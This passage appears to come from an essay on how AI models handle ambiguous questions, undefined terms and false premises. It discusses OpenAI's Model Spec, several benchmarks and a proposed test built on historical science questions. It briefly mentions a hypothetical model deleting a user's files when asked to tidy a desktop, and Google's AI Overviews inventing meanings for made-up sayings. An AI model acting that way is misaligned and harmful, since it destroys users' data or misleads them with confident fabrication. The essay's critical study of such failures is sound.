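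This restriction bears on Jackman's version of charity, in which the answerer predicts what the chemist would say if he learned the facts. The Model Spec's rule implies that even if the answerer predicts he would say "Then I was mistaken," it should give him the facts and let him decide whether to say so. A reply that skips the facts and answers the question he would have asked as a modern chemist treats the answerer's prediction as the chemist's decision.

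Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, the model should cover all the possible readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and seek clarification as needed. OpenAI has asked for something similar since at least February 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from that version that models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The rule was a guideline, the weakest kind in the document, which a user can override implicitly. If the man with the furnace wrote "Just the number, please," that would be enough. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI explained when asking matters most. If a user says "clean up my desktop", the model might delete all his files. To prevent this, OpenAI told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent.

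The chemist who asks the charcoal question wants a figure that doesn't exist, so a rule about intent doesn't settle how to answer him. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That rule has to be separate because an answerer can understand perfectly what someone wants and still have to tell him that he can't have it.

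Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that several considerations already favour, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint applies to examples of misreadings too. A system learns little from being shown that it shouldn't delete a user's files when asked to tidy his desktop, because the answer is obvious. It is much harder to decide whether a system should volunteer that phlogiston doesn't exist when the user has asked only about a mouse.

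### How systems behave in tests

Questions with several readings or a false premise are common. *AmbigQA* (Min and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of the factual questions it examined, which people had typed into Google, were ambiguous. For example, a question about when a film came out may be about its premiere or its general release. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2023) found a false presupposition in about a quarter of 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both datasets gave later researchers a method of collecting questions with a known defect and checking whether a system mentions it.

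Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of this kind in *AbstentionBench*, including questions with false premises, questions that leave out necessary information and questions that nobody can answer. They tested 20 language models and measured how often the models withheld a definite answer when they should have. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves performance on mathematics and science, made models on average 24 per cent worse at withholding answers. This may be because such training usually rewards a final answer but doesn't reward noticing that a problem has none.

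A score for holding back doesn't distinguish well between the replies in the table of five. On the charcoal question, it would count "I can't answer that" as a success, along with the three-sentence reply that explains what charcoal does, though the explanation is much more useful to the chemist. It could also penalise a good reply to the electron-mass question for giving two definite answers.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on complete instructions that had been split into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. Across six kinds of task and 15 models, performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the models got everything at once. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a full solution too soon, and then relied on it too heavily.

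This is some evidence for Sterken and Kirkpatrick's worry about models that stay within their first frame. It also weakens the case for answering with a note rather than asking first, because the calculation above assumed that one more exchange would correct a wrong reading. If a model tends to keep its first interpretation after the user has objected, correcting it takes more than two minutes.

The best-known evidence on undefined terms comes from an informal experiment in April 2025, when people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would explain sayings they had made up. The system explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as a warning that nobody can fool the same person a second time. This interpretation is ingenious and extremely charitable, since it turns nonsense into good advice. But no community used the phrase, so the system had no evidence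 of its meaning beyond the wording. An honest reply would have said that the saying didn't appear to exist and then offered a guess.

Developers have since replaced the models in these tests with much stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the systems of late 2026 make the same mistakes. Stronger models don't remove the tests' other limitation, which is that the researchers already knew what was wrong with each question, and they or an automated judge could recognise a good reply. Developers' checks on their own rules have the same limitation. OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec by having another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade their responses. It checks the grading rubrics against human labels on sample responses, and where they disagree it reviews by hand whether the rubric, the grader or the human was wrong. This review can catch careless labels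 but not errors that every reviewer shares.

Existing tests leave out the case in which a model's concepts are better than those of everyone judging it. Experiments on latent knowledge have tried to imitate this case by hiding the right answers from the training method. For questions of meaning, researchers could imitate it using the history of science, where the tester can know more than the asker. They could collect questions from people who believed in phlogiston, in caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) or in Newton's single kind of mass, and have a system answer them. They could then give each reply to a reader who knows only the old theory, and ask that reader to predict something new, such as whether iron contains what charcoal contains.

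Researchers could tell from a reader's predictions that a reply had replaced the question, even if every sentence in the reply was true. Someone told that charcoal is 90 per cent phlogiston would expect to find phlogiston in iron too, whereas a reader of the three-sentence reply should expect iron to gain weight in the fire without releasing anything. Researchers could also use the predictions to compare a plain answer, a note and a question back by how many errors each leaves and how long the reader takes to reach a prediction.
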